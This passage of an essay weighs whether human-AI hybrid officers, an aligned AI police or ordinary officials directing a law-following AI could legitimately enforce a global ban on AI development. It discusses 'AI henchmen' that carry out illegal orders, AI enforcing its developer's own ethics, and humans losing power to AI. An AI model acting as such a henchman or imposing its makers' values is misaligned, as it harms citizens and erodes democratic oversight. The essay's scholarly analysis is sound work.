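Existing law covers a hybrid officer. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, observe that the commands of modern law are ultimately directed at human beings, even when it regulates companies and states. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many areas of law depend on human concepts such as criminal intent, which are hard to apply to an AI. With a hybrid officer, a court can at least ask what the officer intended.

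She is also a member of the community she polices. She lives under the same ban as the professor, votes in the same elections and can justify herself as one citizen to another. An aligned AI might explain the rule more clearly, but it would not have to live under it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a broader reason to keep rule in human hands. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that states and economies have served people fairly well partly because neither could run without human participation. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to give its citizens a say than one funded by taxes on their work. If AI also does the policing, the state depends on its citizens even less. A human police force would preserve some of that dependence.

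### Whether the officer can explain her decision

The officer can give the professor reasons only if she knows them. Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and limit how far people can take part in those decisions. This can happen without a machine seizing power. His main concern is opacity, meaning people cannot understand why the system decides as it does.

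Danaher gives the example of Amazon warehouses, where software assigns each new item to whatever shelf has room, so very different products end up side by side. The workers know this saves space, but they cannot find anything without the software. Danaher fears public decisions could become similarly hard to follow. He thinks citizens must be able to examine and dispute the factors a system uses, not just know its general purpose.

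The professor therefore needs a more specific explanation than that the police look for likely violators. If she learns that her laboratory's electricity use at night resembled a secret training run, she can show the police the freezers that were using the power.

A closer connection to the machine might not give the officer this information. Some philosophers hold that a person's mind extends into the tools she relies on, so an exocortex's analysis of the evidence might count as the officer's own understanding. Danaher replies that legitimate decisions require *conscious* understanding, and that somebody who uses a calculator doesn't consciously follow its steps. He is not much more hopeful about implants and uploads. Preserving a person in artificial form wouldn't by itself let her understand the algorithms. She might also have to merge with them, along with everyone else, and he doubts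 that individual moral agents would survive the merger.

An exocortex might even make her explanations worse if its conclusions felt like memories. She could sincerely tell the professor that the laboratory's staff had seemed evasive, when the exocortex had based its conclusion on the electricity bill. An official who read the conclusion on a screen would be less likely to make that mistake.

Opacity may matter less for an AI than for a person. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads rulers to violate the public's rights or their own obligations, and that algorithms don't seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense. The paper concludes that critics of rule by algorithm need a different argument, not that such rule is legitimate. If the paper is right, opacity counts more against hybrids than against AI, because a hybrid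 is still a person and owes the professor an explanation. But the professor loses the same year of work and gets no explanation in either case, so it is hard to see why her complaint should be weaker when an AI froze her computers.

### Fair procedure

Lazar names five limits that let people control those who govern them. The first, authorship, requires that people know the rules in advance and have a chance to influence them. A legislature can arrange this no matter who enforces the ban. The other four depend partly on the enforcer, and the table applies them to a hybrid police, an aligned AI acting alone, and an aligned AI directed by officials without implants. The assessments in the table are not Lazar's.

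| Limit on power | Hybrids | Aligned AI alone | Aligned AI under ordinary officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency: people can see how the police apply the rules | Officers can explain their choices, but perhaps not what their exocortices contributed | Depends on how well people can interpret the AI | The same, but a record shows what the AI reported and what the officials ordered |
| Consistency: the police treat like cases alike | Varies between officers | Probably good, since every copy is the same | Good for routine cases, less so where officials decide |
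| Accountability: somebody answers for misconduct | Courts can punish officers, who may blame their exocortices | People can retrain the AI or switch it off, but punishment may mean nothing to it | Courts can punish officials, who may blame the AI |
| Resistibility: people can resist when other limits fail | Officers may refuse unjust orders | The AI refuses only what its makers taught it to refuse | Officials may refuse to give an order, and the AI may refuse to carry it out |

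Hybrids may be harder to hold accountable than they seem, which would weaken what looks like the best argument for their legitimacy. O'Keefe and colleagues note that immunity rules often protect governments and their staff when they break the law. Courts would also have trouble dividing blame between the human and AI parts of a hybrid. If an officer claims that her exocortex made the laboratory look guilty, a judge has no separate report from the exocortex to compare with her decision.

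AI has an advantage in consistency, though not a secure one. Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automated decisions could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Programmers can build their own bias into the software, but they can also test for it and try to remove it.

### A small enhanced class

A police force of 10,000 hybrids would have one officer for every 800,000 people on Earth, whereas an ordinary force has roughly one for every few hundred. Lazar (2024) argues in *Automatic Authorities* that power is more troubling when it can do more to a person, reaches into more of her life and is held by fewer people. A hybrid police force would do badly on all three counts. He also holds that power over others creates a hierarchy even when the powerful treat everyone well, so the objection would remain even if the officers were decent.

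Ordinary police also have power over other people, but most citizens could apply to join them. A hybrid force would be closed to anyone who refused brain surgery, including people who refused on religious or medical grounds. This resembles the old rule that only property owners could hold office, although a poor man could in principle acquire property without having surgery.

People outside the enhanced class would also struggle to check its reasoning. Danaher raises this problem about human review of algorithms. Few citizens or judges could examine a complex system themselves. They would rely on experts to explain it and would rarely feel able to contradict them, so rule by algorithm would become rule by experts. With a hybrid police, the experts best able to follow an officer's reasoning would be other hybrids, quite possibly her colleagues.

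Defenders could answer that everybody already depends on experts. Patients can't check a surgeon's judgement, and most defendants can't follow a complicated legal ruling. Danaher accepts that this is how things are now, but he sees it as a compromise to improve on where possible, and thinks it may break down if the gap between experts and citizens grows too wide. Any competent lawyer can challenge a judge's written reasons without an enhanced brain.

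Hybrids could follow the judges' example and act only on evidence that an unenhanced court could check. An officer might use her implant to find a suspicious laboratory, then prove her case with electricity bills and delivery records. This would largely answer the objection, but it would do the same for an aligned AI, because it hardly matters who found the evidence if a court can check it.

Another answer is to offer implants to everyone, as Musk hoped to do. Danaher considered giving the whole public technologies that improve thinking, but he set demanding conditions. The technologies must work and reach more than a wealthy elite, and people need wide-ranging education about the systems that govern them. He thought modest enhancement, which brings people up to or slightly beyond the best human abilities, might narrow the gap between citizens and experts. Such enhancement would not help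 citizens follow algorithms that no human could understand.

### Ordinary officials and a law-following AI

Officials without implants could direct an aligned AI police, deciding what it investigates and approving its most serious actions. Like hybrids, they are members of the community who can give reasons and stand trial. The danger is that the AI would obey them even when they order it to break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues call such systems "AI henchmen" and warn that a government staffed by them would be much more prone to tyranny.

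Law-following AI is a proposed kind of AI that would be loyal to the people it works for but refuse to do anything illegal for them. If an official ordered it to search a rival politician's computers without a warrant, it would refuse. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea to the traditional law of agency, which assumes that someone acting on another person's behalf still has her own duty to obey the law.

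O'Keefe and colleagues distinguish this from two other kinds of alignment. An intent-aligned AI does what its user wants, so it doesn't protect against a user who wants to commit crimes. A value-aligned AI also follows ethical limits, but its developer usually chooses them. In 2024 Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943, and many people took this as a sign that AI companies were building their employees' politics into their products. People would have a far more serious grievance against a police AI that enforced its developer's ethics.

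They argue that law has a better claim than ethics to set the limits, at least in a republic. Elected representatives make it, independent courts interpret it, and, unlike ethics, it has established ways to settle disputes about what it means.

The proposal depends on AI reliably obeying the law, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current alignment methods can't guarantee this. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) tested whether AI models could follow the *Bluebook*, a detailed American guide to legal citation, and argued that if models can't manage rules like these, they are unlikely to manage law that people dispute and keep changing. Newer models may do better, but the study's distinction between passing a law exam and obeying rules unaided will still apply. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe the technology only as "plausibly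 desirable".

Perfect obedience to existing law might not be enough either. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* points out that some actions are harmless when a person does them but damaging when AI does them at superhuman speed or scale. An officer may read a stranger's public posts, for example, but a machine could read everybody's and work out who is likely to protest. A hybrid could do the same through her exocortex, so both AI and hybrid police would need new laws.

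The largest gap in the argument is that the world has no legislature. The case for law depends on republican institutions, but an AI police would operate in every country, including dictatorships. An AI that obeyed a dictator's laws would enforce his oppression. A treaty could set common limits, but only for the states that joined it. Hybrids would face the same problem, since an officer's human core doesn't give her authority over people who had no say in appointing her.

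None of these difficulties gives hybrids an advantage over ordinary officials. Officials might unthinkingly approve whatever the AI proposes, but so might hybrids. Somebody has to interpret the law in hard cases, and O'Keefe and colleagues cite the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's view that this person must be democratically appointed or open to democratic criticism. A judge without an implant can meet that condition. Even Kulveit and colleagues' argument supports ordinary officials at least as well, because a state can depend on 10,000 enhanced officers without depending on the rest of its citizens.

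Until somebody can build a reliably aligned AI, officials could work with inspectors and narrow tools. This would keep humans involved in enforcement without requiring aligned AI or implants.

Enhancement might still be useful for checking the police. Danaher concludes that the most workable response to algocracy may combine a legal right to human review with some enhancement, possibly including human-machine partnerships. Enhanced auditors working for the public could find errors that ordinary auditors would miss, without needing the power to arrest anybody. They could do this on either path.

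### What people say they would accept

Public opinion seems to favour human control, although the evidence is thin. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 2024 poll by Fathom in which 84 per cent of respondents supported guaranteeing human oversight so that AI serves "the best interest of the people". The wording makes it hard to say no, and the question didn't mention police or people with implants. Somebody who wants human oversight might be content with an official who has no implants.

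A more useful experiment would describe the raid on the professor's laboratory to several groups, changing only who ordered it: an officer with an implant, an AI, or an official using an AI. Researchers could ask each group whether the decision was fair and whether the professor should obey it. They should also vary whether the raid was a mistake, because people may tolerate an unfamiliar kind of police until it wrongs someone. Even then, the answers would show whom people are willing to obey, which is useful for keeping order, but not who has the right to give orders.

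### Surveillance and consent

An AI police has to carry out a lot of surveillance, whoever runs it. Lazar counts surveillance as a harm in itself and notes that software can now read employees' messages or track faces across a city without many people watching. Danaher describes a 2014 case in which the European Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store data about their customers for up to two years. The court found this to be a "particularly serious interference" with privacy and the protection of personal data. An AI police that searched private computers for forbidden research would interfere with both far more.

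At first the burden could fall mainly on chip factories and data centres, but on either path it would reach people's homes if the ban lasted long enough.

The hybrid path adds a kind of surveillance that the direct path can avoid. To check that an exocortex serves its owner, inspectors may have to examine what passes between it and her brain. They would then be reading her half-formed wishes, perhaps including feelings she has not admitted to herself, rather than the machine records they would read on the direct path.

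Some enforcement would make disobedience impossible. Turchin imagined the AI police as an operating system for most of the world's computers, and such a system could block forbidden programs. Lazar's similar thought experiment describes Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual society whose designers make every forbidden act impossible. Nobody there needs to threaten or punish anyone, but he argues that people can still ask what gave the designers the right to choose the rules. They have also lost the ability to resist, which is the last safeguard when rulers go wrong. Putting a human core in charge of the operating system would not restore that ability.

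The police can't depend on the consent of each of eight billion people, because a single refusal would stop them. Lazar's democratic standard is easier to meet, since it covers citizens who had a chance to take part and chose not to. But an American election can't authorise anyone to search computers in Kenya. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple decided how contact tracing on most of the world's smartphones would balance privacy against public health, and Lazar objects that the health authorities of democracies should have made that choice. A coalition led by the United States and China, as in the treaty Scher and colleagues drafted, would make a much bigger choice for countries that never joined.

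People not yet born can't consent either, and after 60 years they would make up most of the population under the ban. Legislatures could reduce this problem by letting the police's powers expire every ten years unless they voted to renew them, but the ban could collapse at each vote. If every renewal had a 95 per cent chance of passing, the ban would have a 95 per cent chance of lasting 20 years, which would take one renewal, and about a 77 per cent chance of lasting 60 years, which would take five.
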